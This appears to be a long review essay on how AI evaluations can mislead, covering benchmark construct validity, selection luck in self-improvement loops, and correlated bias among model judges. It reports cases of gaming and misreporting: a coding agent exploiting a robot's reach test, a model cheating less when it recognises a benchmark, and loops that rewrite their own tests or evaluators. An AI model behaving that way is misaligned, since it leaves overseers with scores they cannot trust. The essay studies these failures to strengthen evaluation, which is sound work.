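The worked example is a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik. They observe that today's AI systems learn almost nothing after release, because human experts manage all the training. Their design has one part that learns by observing (System A), one that learns by acting (System B) and one that decides when to use each (System M). They suggest testing the whole system by counting how many trials it needs to learn a new task compared with a person, and how many hours of speech it needs to acquire language as a child does.

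Kalaitzidis agrees with their diagnosis but finds that the tests treat learning as improvement on specified tasks, the idea they wanted to leave behind. The audit examines what each account of learning invoked in the claim would require.

| Account of learning | What a system would need | Proposed measure | What would tell the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernetics, the study of feedback | To correct itself in real time from the environment's response | Trials needed to learn a task | Interrupt the feedback and see whether learning changes |
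| Situated cognition | Competence that responds to its setting | Performance against people | Vary the task, surroundings and social context unpredictably |
| Sociocultural theory | Learning through tools, signs and social relations | Hours of exposure to language | Set tasks that require these aids and see whether performance depends on them |
| Ecological psychology | Active perception in a real environment | Measures of exposure | Make the system perceive and act in surroundings nobody controls |
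| Meta-control | To choose its own data and ways of learning | Comparison with human thresholds | Compare it with a version that outsiders steer |

The feedback row is the best example of the method. A system that adapts to its surroundings and one that already learned the pattern in training might need the same number of trials. If the tester cuts the feedback, only the adaptive one should get worse. A tester who only counted trials would not have thought of this experiment. The paper also proposes running such experiments in large open-world video games, but warns that a game could become another target once developers train for it.

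Other rows of the audit are less convincing. Dupoux and colleagues could reply that they cited these traditions as inspiration and use "learning" to mean only what their tests measure. Kalaitzidis answers that Dupoux and colleagues base their claim on the traditions, so they must keep what the traditions treat as essential. But Kalaitzidis also describes the traditions as partly incompatible and says that some of them deny that competence can exist apart from its context, which would make "autonomous learning" incoherent as a goal. If that is right, no test could satisfy every row, and the problem is a confused claim rather than a bad benchmark.

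The demand for a mechanism also makes more sense for some claims than for others. If a model breaks into a protected network, a security team knows the model can do it, whatever happened inside the model. But a claim of safety also covers situations that nobody has tested, so it matters whether the model behaves well only because it recognizes the test. The experiment in which Fable 5.2 cheated less once a sentence mentioned a benchmark amounts to applying the fourth step of the procedure to good behavior.

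### What screening removed before experts saw it

An experiment on personality questionnaires for people gives more direct evidence of how a framing works. Language models can write hundreds of plausible items, such as "I keep track of my tasks". Experts can't read them all, so software first selects the ones worth reviewing. In *What Reaches Expert Review?*, Brooks (2026) kept the same items and changed how the software selected them.

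Two language models wrote 32,000 items for the Big Five, a standard scheme of five personality traits. Brooks divided each trait into four attributes, such as "curious" and "creative" for openness, for a total of 20. An embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that similar meanings lie close together, then compared the items with each other and with descriptions of the attributes. Statistical methods removed near-duplicates and items that did not fit consistently into any group. The software used the remaining items to fill a 40-item form for experts, with two items per attribute, and 40 more places for alternates.

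When this procedure was run on the same items with five different embedding models, the resulting forms shared a median of only 6 items out of 40. Changing a later rule to require support from both statistical methods, instead of either one, had a smaller effect, and those forms shared a median of 29 items. Every form the software could complete covered all 20 attributes, so an expert who received one would have had no sign that a different embedding model would have led to mostly different questions.

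An overlap of six out of 40 is less alarming than it sounds, because each attribute had about 400 candidate items and two forms drawn at random would usually share none. The rankings also agreed fairly well overall and diverged mainly near the cutoff. The low overlap does no harm if the substitute items are equally good, but nobody knows whether they are, because Brooks has no expert judgments or respondents' answers yet.

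The loss of whole attributes is harder to dismiss. Each batch of 80 items began with 20 for each of four attributes. Under the stricter statistical method, an attribute lost all its items in 119 of 1,596 cases with one embedding model and in 27 of 1,600 with another. The surviving items often formed neater groups, and they could still form the expected four after one attribute had vanished, because another had split in two. Results on a structural check could therefore improve even when the items covered less of the intended content. Pooling many batches filled the gaps in the final forms, but a team that generated only one batch would not have had that protection.

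One arrangement in the study closely resembles a self-confirming loop. For half of the material, the language model received written definitions of the attributes as guidance, and the software later ranked the items by their closeness to those same definitions. Brooks therefore treats the ranking as a way to set priorities, not as independent evidence of quality. If the definition of "humble" were too narrow, the model would write items that fit it, the software would rank those items highly, and the experts would see a tidy but narrow set.

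### Why oversight adapts more slowly than the systems

Experts could in principle notice such a narrowing and revise the definition. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that AI systems adapt to measurement too quickly for institutions to do this. When Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests, its engineers had to understand the test, design software to detect it and install that software in cars. An AI model needs none of these steps if the benchmark feeds into its reward, because training adjusts the model to whatever scores well. Training also seldom misses the obvious ways to raise a score that people overlook or ignore.

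Institutions usually wait for a test to fail and then replace it with a harder one. Using the management theorist Chris Argyris's distinction, Gasser and colleagues call this single-loop learning. In double-loop learning, an institution examines which assumption made the old test look adequate. Gasser and colleagues want regulators and auditors to check regularly whether a metric still measures what it was meant to measure, and to let each evaluation framework expire unless someone revalidates it. Warning signs include sudden saturation, shrinking differences between the best systems, and benchmark gains that do not appear in use.

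The claim that nothing stands between the evaluation and the model's adaptation is true of a score used as a training reward, but too strong for evaluation in general. A sealed test does not feed into training, and a developer who reads its results decides what to change. Much of the article also concerns Goodhart's law rather than bad definitions. In one of its two main examples, Volkswagen's regulators knew what they meant by emissions. In the other, the Hubble telescope's mirror was designed to the right shape but was off by about two microns because the instruments used to verify it were miscalibrated. The article's imagined platform that maximizes "user engagement" is closer to the present problem, because the number may be accurate and the owners still have to ask whether engagement is what they should have wanted.

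### Whether people define things better

Keeping models out of the definition step would solve the problem only if people wrote sound definitions, and human-written benchmarks suggest that they often don't. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Just over half offered any evidence of construct validity. Models had generated some of the data in 31% of the benchmarks, so they cannot be the main cause of the weak definitions.

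Desai and colleagues grouped benchmarks by the concept they claim to measure and checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked models similarly. For concepts such as refusal and bias, the correlations were often near zero or negative. In one popular bias benchmark, a model must answer which of two people is strong, given only that both go to the gym. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model can get this wrong through poor reasoning, without any prejudice. The benchmark's accuracy score, often the only measure of bias that developers report, correlated better with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Whether a model did the grading was also a better predictor of similar rankings than whether the benchmarks claimed to measure the same concept.

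This is the best experimental support for the view, because it shows that two tests with the same name can measure different things. It does not show that either test is bad. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that bias may have several unrelated parts, and they chose the groupings themselves.

Careful analysis of a definition may not settle the matter either. Kalaitzidis expects independent researchers who follow the four steps to reach comparable requirements, and treats any disagreement as a finding about their theories. No one has yet tried this with several analysts, and there is reason to expect their requirements to differ. According to *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026), philosophers of psychology have three influential accounts of construct validity. On one, a test is valid if its scores relate to other measures as theory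 predicts. On another, validity depends on the evidence and assumptions that connect a score to its use. An analyst who followed either could accept a test that fails the demand for a mechanism.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated 19 studies of properties that could let an AI system escape human control. One such property is situational awareness, a model's ability to know and use facts about itself and its circumstances. The review rated it "weakly implausible" on the evidence, but a stricter reading of the same studies gave "highly implausible" and a more generous one "weakly plausible". The result depends largely on whether a model that recognizes a published test is aware of its situation or merely remembers the questions. The rating covers models up to mid-2025. Later models plainly do recognize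 tests, but the disagreement about what counts as awareness remains.

That review also used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to list possible weaknesses in each study. The three human raters had done their own analysis beforehand and scored separately, but no strict rule kept the models' lists out of the scoring. Uuk and colleagues disclose the lists as a partly shared input, which makes agreement among the raters somewhat weaker evidence than three separate opinions would be.

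### One framing across many tests

A model can spread a single framing much further than a person can. Suppose, for illustration, that any one author has a 30% chance of overlooking a certain kind of failure. If five people write tests independently, the chance that all five overlook it is about 0.2%. If one model writes all five tests and tends to make the same omission each time, the chance stays close to 30%, and good results on all five tests wrongly look like independent confirmations.

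Research on scoring guides suggests that models do omit criteria that experts would include. *RubricBench* (2026) compared the criteria that models and human experts write for judging answers. The best method recovered 53.8% of the experts' criteria, even though people had supplied it with general criteria to start from. A larger share of the models' criteria hardly mattered (17.9%, against 10.1% for people). *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that replacing a model's criteria with human ones raised the accuracy of judgments by an average of 27% in a set of hard comparisons. It also reports that one model's criteria agree with each other but differ considerably from those of other models. A developer who asks the same model for a second scoring guide will therefore probably get much the same criteria in different words.

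Models repeat themselves in the test items too. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had three leading models write texts in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, for a test of translation into English. They told the models to vary the topics, lengths and styles, but each model's texts still resembled its own texts on other topics more than they resembled another model's. When an independent metric graded the translations, a model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher, out of three, on its own texts than on the other models'. The effect grew when the model also did the grading, but Xu and colleagues expect it to be small in widely used languages, where models write more varied text.

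Researchers disagree about how far different models share one framing. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and reported that the answers fell into two groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and found one dominant idea and many rarer ones, with the river in 80.5% of answers and the weaver in 13.6%. It also showed that time was among the least varied of 12 topics, and that the original study had no human answers for comparison. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) added that comparison and found that models' answers clustered more tightly than people's in every language it tested. Answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for answers from different models.

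Metaphors are very different from lists of dangers, but if the same pattern holds, a developer looking for what a definition leaves out should learn more by asking a different model than by asking the same one again, and more still by asking several people. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a suitable prompt also makes a model's answers more varied. This could help reveal a failure that the model can identify but seldom mentions, but it would not reveal one that the model cannot identify.

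## Does a rising score show a better system?

A score can rise without any improvement in the system, even when the developer has defined the capability well and written fair questions to test it. This happens because the developer keeps whichever version scores best, and every finite test favors some versions by luck. Chen, Zhu and Zheng therefore distinguish product claims from process claims. A product claim is that the final system is better than the one the developer started with. A process claim is about how the system got there, for instance that gains build up from round to round, that a second run would reproduce them, or that the system has become better at improving itself. A higher final score bears directly only on the product claim, and it can mislead even there because the chosen version may have scored well by luck.

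### How a score rises when nothing improves

Suppose a loop scores its starting system on a fixed test, then scores *N* proposals one after another, keeping each one that beats the best score so far. Suppose also that every proposal is exactly as good as the starting system, so each score is the same true value plus a random error. Assume for now that the errors are independent, follow the same distribution and never produce a tie.

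Proposal number *i* replaces the current system only if it has the highest of the first *i* + 1 scores, counting the starting one. Each of those scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance is 1/(*i* + 1). Adding up these chances gives the expected number of accepted changes:

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*N* + 1).

For 99 proposals, the sum is about 4.2.

The loop ends with the highest of *N* + 1 scores. If the errors are normally distributed with standard error σ (the typical size of the error in one score), the expected gain is σ times the average maximum of *N* + 1 draws from a standard normal distribution. For 100 draws, the average maximum is 2.51, so the expected gain is 2.51σ.

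On a 400-question test, a system with 50% accuracy has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or 2.5 percentage points. The expected gain is 2.5 × 2.51, or about 6.3 points. The developer would see about four successful changes and a rise from 50% to 56%, but on average would see no gain on a fresh set of questions.

| Proposals tried | Accepted changes | Gain in standard errors | Gain on 400 questions |
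|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.9 | 1.98 | 5.0 points |
| 99 | 4.2 | 2.51 | 6.3 points |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 3.24 | 8.1 points |

More proposals make the false gain larger, though slowly. More questions make it smaller, and a test four times as long halves it.

The false gain of 6.3 points assumes that the versions' errors are independent, but versions of one system usually answer the same questions, so their errors overlap. If the 400 questions happen to be easy, every version scores higher and none gains an advantage. If this shared part gives the errors of any two versions a correlation of ρ, the false gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). It falls to 4.4 points when ρ is 0.5 and to 2.0 when ρ is 0.9. The expected number of accepted changes remains 4.2 unless the errors are identical, in which case the loop accepts none, because only the part that the versions do not share decides which one scores highest.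 A long list of accepted changes is therefore even weaker evidence of progress than the gain in score.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng treat the result as a reference point, not as a limit on what real loops can do. A developer can measure a particular loop's false gain with a null control, which runs the same loop with shuffled feedback or with proposals that cannot help.

### The size of the overstatement in practice

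*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this effect in working loops. Small Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions for three tasks: classifying questions (TREC), sorting bank customers' queries (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). In each round, the model wrote four new versions of its instructions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of selection questions. Another 600 questions, which the loop never used, gave a much better estimate of true accuracy.

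The final score exceeded accuracy on the 600 questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The results on Banking77 were very close to the imaginary loop above. With 16 selection questions, the average score rose by 12.5 points while accuracy on the unused questions fell by 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

On TREC, however, the same procedure produced large real gains. The smallest model gained 13.7 points on the unused questions with 16 selection questions and 24.2 with 256. A score can therefore be inflated whether or not the system has really improved, and a developer can't tell which has happened from the development score alone.

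Hu and Tang found the same problem in GEPA, an existing program for improving prompts. With 16 validation questions, its own scores implied a gain of 38.8 points on TREC, where the real gain was 19.2, and of 18.8 points on Banking77, where it was 1.2. (GEPA's developers report separate test results, so this does not undermine their published gains.)

Hu and Tang removed the average bias by scoring the starting and current instructions on 64 questions that had played no part in selection. This audit took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a loop with 16 selection questions uses on its candidates. The typical error in the reported gain fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as many of the gains. They estimate that confirming a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

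Over whole runs, none of the stricter rules for accepting changes that Hu and Tang tested beat the simple rule of keeping whatever scores better. One possible reason is that a version with a lucky score is harder for later versions to beat, so the simple rule becomes stricter as the run goes on. The data fit this explanation, but Hu and Tang did not isolate the effect.

In the forest-type experiment by Sun and colleagues, nearly all of the measured gain was real. Keeping the best-scoring candidate overstated a gain of about 7 points by only 0.43. With 2,000 evaluation examples and up to 1,600 proposals, independent errors could have produced a false gain of as much as 3.8 points, so overlapping errors probably kept the overstatement small. With 10,000 examples, the true gain was 7.19 points and the overstatement was 0.15, although 71 of the accepted changes across 30 runs brought no improvement.

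### A robot that passed its tests for 123 rounds

Passing tests can fail to produce a better system for reasons other than selection luck. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, Wang (2026) had coding agents improve the software of a simulated household robot. The main task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge, which took about fifteen steps. To be accepted, a change had to fix a recorded failure and then pass comparisons with the old version on fresh scenes and on a separate task. Changes kept passing for 123 rounds over several weeks, but the robot never completed the fridge task.

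The tests were partly at fault. For much of the run, the software counted an object as within reach if it was inside a sphere around the base of the robot's arm. The agent learned to park the robot so that the object was right at the sphere's surface. In hundreds of recorded successes, the object was within a millimeter of that surface, and the arm could not reach it in the grasp that followed. The rule also let through about two dozen changes without requiring any improvement on the fresh scenes, because the old version was already doing so well there. Those changes only had to pass a replay of the failures their author had seen.

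Some of the improvements were real but had almost no effect on the task. Suppose the robot reaches a step with probability *r*, and after succeeding at it completes everything that remains with probability *c*. Raising the success rate of that step by Δ raises the success rate of the whole task by

*r* × Δ × *c*.

If *r* and *c* were both 10% (invented figures), a 30-percentage-point improvement in grasping would raise task success by only 0.3 points. In the actual runs, more than half of the attempts at the fridge task failed at the first step, and almost none reached the fifth. In round 118, the agent found a better way to grasp, which won repeated comparisons on unseen scenes. The robot then went five more rounds without completing any of its tasks. The comparisons tested the grasp fairly, but they could not show whether the robot had improved at the fridge task as a whole.

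Even completing a task did not always show skill. The robot sometimes succeeded at a simpler task, moving an object to the sink, but mostly because it opened its gripper somewhere else and the object happened to fall in. A loop that rewarded such successes would have reinforced actions that worked only by luck.

People made 113 repairs to the tests, memory and other surrounding software, about two for every change the loop accepted. The agent was the first to identify several of the faults they repaired. Wang found that when the agent declined to change a skill and explained why, it had often noticed a real bug in the test. An agent that must not control its tests can therefore help people find faults in them.

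### A coding agent whose gains shrank elsewhere

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that rewrites the software around its language model. Earlier systems of this kind based each edit on a single attempt at a task, usually a failed one. This system also bases some edits on comparisons between one agent's attempts at different tasks or between different agents' attempts at the same task. On the 60 programming tasks used to guide the rewriting, success rose from 50.8% to 93.2%. The researchers then froze the agent and tested it on subsets of two other benchmarks.

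| | Starting agent | Mendel Gödel Machine | Rival method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that guided the search (Polyglot) | 50.8% | 93.2% | 77.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 26.7% | 13.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 55.0% | 43.3% |

The score rose 42.4 points in development but only 10.0 and 13.3 points on other benchmarks. Lucky selection is unlikely to explain much of the difference. With 60 tasks and 24 rounds of editing, the calculation above gives a false gain of about 13 points at most, far below 42. It is more likely that the search made changes that suited those 60 tasks or that kind of programming. The other benchmarks also involve larger codebases or more programming languages, so even a sound improvement might help less there.

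The results on the other benchmarks are good evidence that something useful carried over, but the size of the gains is uncertain. If each subset had 60 tasks, as the percentages suggest, the gains are six and eight tasks, and the rival lost two on SWE-bench Pro. The researchers acknowledge that the cost of the search limited how many times they could repeat it.

An evolved agent reportedly gained 17 and 30 points after being moved to two other language models. The trials show that the improvement did not depend on one model, but not that it extends to new tasks, because they used the same tasks that had guided the agent's evolution.

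### Whether the gains build up and repeat

Repeating the loop may also contribute little to a real improvement in the product. When Hu and Tang ran their loop with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, the score on TREC rose by 37 to 39 points. The first round delivered 90–112% of the final gain, so nearly all of it came from replacing a one-sentence instruction with a proper one. They then restarted the loop from a good instruction, using 16 selection questions. The reported score on TREC rose by 12.5 points, while accuracy on unused questions fell by 2.2 points.

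Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a similar slowdown in ECG-RSI, which improves the analysis of heart recordings. Over three rounds, its error rate on the cases that supplied feedback fell from 39.6% to 21.3%. On seven outside benchmarks, it gained 13.07, 3.01 and then 0.38 points, and results on three of the seven got worse in the last round. A developer who tested only the final version would have seen a large total gain but not that improvement had nearly stopped.

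Testing one finished system many times reduces the uncertainty about that system, but it can't show whether the loop found it by luck or would do as well in a second run. In MedForge-RSI, a loop for detecting faked medical images, the best result from a single run often failed to recur in others. Only complete reruns from the same starting point can show this, and they are expensive when each involves weeks of work by agents.

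### Whether the system got better at improving itself

Some developers claim that the improver, the part of the system that proposes changes, has itself become better. That would make self-improvement recursive, since a better improver could find improvements its predecessor would have missed.

An ordinary run cannot establish whether later improvers are better, because both the improver and the system it works on change after each round. Suppose an early improver raises performance by 0.1 and a later one raises it by 0.8. The later improver may be better, or it may have started from a system that was easier to improve.

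Chen, Zhu and Zheng give an example with two states of a system, A and B, which both score zero. Any improver raises A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8. If a run applies its early improver to A and its later one to B, the second gain is 0.7 larger, even though the two improvers are equally good. The table compares this explanation with the opposite one, in which the improver accounts for the whole difference.

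| Pairing | Gain if the improver makes no difference | Gain if only the improver matters |
|---|---|---|
| Early improver on A (the run tries this) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Later improver on B (the run tries this) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Later improver on A (the run never tries this) | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Early improver on B (the run never tries this) | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The explanations predict the same results for everything the run records. Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove that whenever the state of the system determines which improver it has, any set of results can be explained exactly without the improver having any effect. Repeating the run does not help, because each repetition pairs systems with improvers in the same way. Shrinking gains also do not show that the improver has got worse, since a system close to a perfect score has little left to gain.

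The remedy is to test an improver with a starting system it hasn't yet been paired with. A swap test gives the earlier and later improvers identical copies of one starting system and the same budget, so that only the improver differs. The tester then audits the systems they produce. Matching the starting scores is not enough, because different systems can have the same score, as A and B do at zero.

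Such tests have given varying results. MetaRSI gave one copy of a system to its original improver and another to its updated improver. On data kept out of the search, the original added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2. In STOP, an earlier system that rewrites its own improvement program, the rewritten program did better than the original with GPT-4 but not with the weaker models GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. AIDE², a system that improves AI research agents, compared an agent it had discovered with a human-designed one in the role of improver. After three runs each, they finished at 0.780 and 0.782, and its developers called the result inconclusive.

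A more common experiment lets the improver change in one run and freezes it in another. Comparing the two runs can show whether allowing changes is worthwhile over the whole run. But after the first few rounds the improvers are working on different systems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the improver's own contribution.

The swap test requires an improver that can work on something other than itself. When a model trains its own weights, the improver and the product are the same object, so testers can't swap one without the other. They can still ask the old and new models to improve some third thing. In tests of a system called MASS, for example, two generations of a model optimized workflows for the same tasks. That comparison measures skill at optimizing workflows, which may or may not carry over to training.

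### What 90 studies tested

To learn how often researchers collect such evidence, Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched for papers posted by October 17, 2026 that mention recursive self-improvement in the title or abstract. They found 114 in which someone built and ran an improvement loop, and 90 of these call their own system recursively self-improving.

| What the evidence would support | What the researchers looked for | Studies that report it |
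|---|---|---|
| The final system is better | Test tasks that no one used for any selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Gains build up | Audits at several rounds | 27 of the 45 that claim it |
| The loop would work again | At least two audited runs of the whole loop | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| The improver got better | A swap test with equal budgets | 4 of the 26 that claim it |
| The loop beats other uses of the same resources | A comparison at an equal budget | 33 of 90 (37%) |
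| The gain exceeds selection luck | A null control | 17 of 90 (19%) |

Nine studies report no test beyond the development tasks, while 54 report a test on untouched tasks. Another 27 fall somewhere in between. In 14 of those 27, the researchers also used the test to make some choice, such as which saved version to report, and each such choice gave them another chance to pick a score that was high by luck.

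Evidence for better improvers is lacking more because of how the experiments are designed than because there are too few of them. Of the 26 studies that claim a better improver, 23 report a related comparison, and 22 of those favor the researchers' own method. Most of these comparisons test something other than that claim, so more experiments of the same design would not support it.

In 14 of the 90 studies, the system changed its own evaluator, scoring guide or tests. Eight of those report no fixed outside reference to control the changes, so criterion drift may account for some of the rise in their development scores. In their survey of self-improvement research, Chen and colleagues draw the field's main distinction between improvement against a fixed outside evaluator and loops that also alter their own criteria.

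The counts cover what researchers reported, not everything they did, and a missing control does not mean the gain was false. It is also unknown how often gains fail to carry over, because 64 of the 90 studies do not report development and audit scores in a way that would show a disagreement. Of all 114 studies, 24 disclose at least one gain that an audit confirmed only partly or not at all. One of these is A-Evolve-Training, the system that ran a model's later training stages without people. It used a public leaderboard inside its loop, and its development score reached record highs while its performance on the external target did not improve.

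Process evidence is also scarce in papers that don't use the label. Chen, Zhu and Zheng applied the same criteria to 20 well-known works on self-improvement, nearly all from outside their search. Nine used untouched test tasks, five audited repeated runs, and one of the eight that claimed a better improver ran the swap test with equal budgets.

### The errors of the census's own AI reader

Chen, Zhu and Zheng also used a language model in their own measurement. It read every paper, proposed an answer to each question about the study's design and cited the passage that supported the answer. A person then answered the same questions for a random sample of 30 papers without seeing the model's answers. Another reader settled the 177 disagreements from the full text, without knowing which answer came from whom. The reader sided with the person 174 times and with the model-assisted reading three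 times.

The most basic question was whether a study had used test tasks that played no part in selection. Of the 29 sampled studies that remained eligible, 66% had done so according to the AI-assisted reading, but 41% according to the settled answers. An answer supported by a genuine quotation can still be wrong, because a paper may describe its test set as held out in one section and mention in an appendix that the researchers used it to choose the final version.

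The assistant was too lenient in some cases, but it also missed useful evidence. It found null controls in 7% of the sample and audits at several rounds in 24%, while the settled figures were 28% and 45%. Correcting every count downward would therefore have been a mistake. The count of swap tests is more reliable, because a separate coder who had not seen the earlier answers examined the improver comparisons.

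The 60% for untouched test tasks is probably too high. Among the sampled studies that call their systems recursively self-improving, the settled figure is 45%, though from only 22 papers. After comparing the two readings, Chen, Zhu and Zheng clarified their rules and applied them to all the papers, again with a model's help. This second attempt gave 41% for the sample. Its closeness to the settled figure is weak evidence that the new rules work, because the disagreements that shaped them came from those same papers. The second attempt found untouched tasks in 64% of the other 85 studies, but no person has checked those answers one by one, apart from the improver comparisons.

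## Does a judge from another model family make the measurement independent?

Auditing a system on questions that weren't used during development removes the advantage of a lucky score, but it doesn't remove a bias shared by the audit's grader and the judge that guided development. Developers often try to avoid a shared bias by having another company's model grade the audit. This helps only to the extent that the second model makes different mistakes from the first, and coming from a different company doesn't guarantee that.

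### How much of the bias reaches the audit

Chen, Zhu and Zheng express the problem as a formula. Let *u* be a system's true quality and *b* the amount by which the development judge systematically overrates it. The development score is then *u* + *b* plus noise, and the audit score is *u* + λ*b* plus noise. The coefficient λ measures how much of the bias the audit's grader shares. It is 0 if the grader's errors are unrelated to the development judge's, and 1 if the audit repeats the bias in full. Provided that the audit's noise doesn't favor the systems the loop selects, it averages out when one compares the final system with the first:

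audited gain = true gain + λ × (rise in *b*).

Suppose the bias rises by 8 points during development and λ is 0.5. The audit then overstates the gain by 0.5 × 8 = 4 points. A system that has not improved appears 4 points better, and a 3-point improvement appears to be 7 points.

A constant bias cancels out in this comparison. But the bias can grow when a loop keeps changes because the judge scores them highly. If each of eight accepted changes raises the bias by one point, it grows by eight points in total.

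The formula has no term for model family. Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out that judges from different families can share a bias, and that the same model may share less of it under a different prompt. To measure λ, a developer needs a reference whose errors are unrelated to the bias, such as an executable check or expert labels. Suppose that on the same unused questions the development judge reports a gain of 10 points, the audit's judge reports 6 and the experts report 2. The bias has risen by 8 points and the audit overstates the gain by 4, so λ is 4/8, or 0.5. If experts could label everything, the developer wouldn't need a judge, so in practice a developer would estimate λ from a labeled sample and hope it holds for the rest.

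### A model trained on its own verdicts

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows how inaccurate a judge's verdicts can be. The main experiment used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with numerical answers. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote four answers to each training question and then judged them without an answer key. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. After two rounds, Zhou tested the model on 1,319 new questions and checked its answers against the known solutions, which neither the model nor the judge ever saw.

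The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, averaged over three runs, while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. The wrong answers were shorter on average and neatly set out, with no new formatting tricks, but their arithmetic was wrong.

To check whether the training method caused the inflation, Zhou repeated the procedure with true answers in place of the judge's verdicts. The gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy changed by less than 0.01, and accuracy rose by 0.03. The inflation therefore came from training the model on the judge's verdicts.

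When Google's Gemma-3-12B filled both roles, the pass rate rose without any gain in accuracy in three of five runs, and the other two showed no inflation. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B showed a weaker effect than Qwen3-4B, probably because it judged its own work more strictly. At the start, it accepted 13% of its own wrong answers, compared with 65% for Qwen3-4B.

### Why the gap was large only where accuracy was low

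Let *A* be the share of answers that are right, *F* the judge's false-positive rate and *M* its false-negative rate, the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge passes *A*(1 − *M*) + (1 − *A*)*F* of all answers. Subtracting *A* gives the gap between the pass rate and the truth:

gap = (1 − *A*)*F* − *A* × *M*.

In one of Zhou's runs, the trained model was right 20% of the time, and the judge accepted 91% of the wrong answers and rejected about 3.5% of the right ones. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the model's true accuracy was therefore 0.80 × 0.91 − 0.20 × 0.035, or about 0.72.

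Since *F* cannot exceed 1, the gap cannot exceed 1 − *A*. Accuracy was low in the main experiment because Zhou made the model answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. When the model could reason at length, it started at 84% accuracy, and the gap after training was 0.086. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions, the model was 89% accurate. The gap there was slightly negative because the judge rejected more right answers than it accepted wrong ones.

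A judge can be unreliable even when the gap is small. In the version with full reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, but the gap was small because there were few wrong answers. A developer who validates a judge on easy questions could therefore be badly misled when the same judge grades work at the limit of a model's ability.

Zhou lowered accuracy on purpose, but the problem also appeared in ordinary programming tasks without that restriction or any training. A small Qwen model wrote 16 programs for each problem and judged them itself. Picking a program it approved of raised the gap from 0.20 for a single attempt to 0.59 for the best of 16, but the share of chosen programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

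### The same wrong answers before other judges

Zhou also gave the mathematics answers to judges that were not used in training. The table covers the mildest of the three runs. The last column, calculated from Zhou's error rates, divides the rise in each judge's gap by the rise in the training judge's gap to give a rough value of λ.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Approximate λ |
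|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65% | 91% | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 0.76 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, all must accept | 44% | 55% | 0.35 |

On these figures, a judge from another family shared less of the bias than a larger judge from the same family, but it still shared some. Gemma's λ is closer to Qwen3-14B's than to Llama's, so a judge's family would have been a poor guide to how much of the bias it shared.

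A judge can also have a low λ and still be poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. After training, Llama accepted 57% of the wrong answers and only 65% of the right ones. Its λ was low partly because it had begun to reject more right answers, which offset some of its extra false acceptances in the total.

The panel of three families was hardly stricter than Llama alone. It accepted 55% of the wrong answers in this run and an average of 65% over all three runs, which would put its λ at about 0.75. Before training, the three judges unanimously accepted 44% of wrong answers, while their separate acceptance rates would have given 24% if their errors were independent. After training, the same calculation gives 47%. By then, the panel accepted wrong answers mostly because each judge accepted so many on its own, and correlation between their errors accounted for the rest.

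Judges also made correlated errors on programs. In Zhou's coding test, three judges accepted the same 16.4% of the wrong programs, 2.4 times the share expected if their errors were independent. But two of those judges were Qwen models, so this is weaker evidence about judges from different families than the mathematics result.

### Why a panel can share one weakness

Zhou's explanation is that a judge without an answer key responds largely to how plausible an answer looks. An answer that looks right to one judge tends to look right to the others. Suppose half of all wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of the plausible ones and 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts half of the wrong answers. If their errors were independent, all three would accept 12.5% of the wrong answers. Because they tend to accept the same ones, the figure is instead 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5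 × 0.1³, or about 36%. Training that made every wrong answer look plausible would raise it to 73%.

Changing the voting rule doesn't solve the problem. Zhou proves that if every judge is more likely to accept an answer that looks more plausible, so is any panel in which an extra vote to accept never changes the verdict from accept to reject. Majority and unanimity rules both meet this condition. The proof assumes that the judges respond to the same kind of plausibility. A panel can still work well if one member reliably rejects the errors that fool the others.

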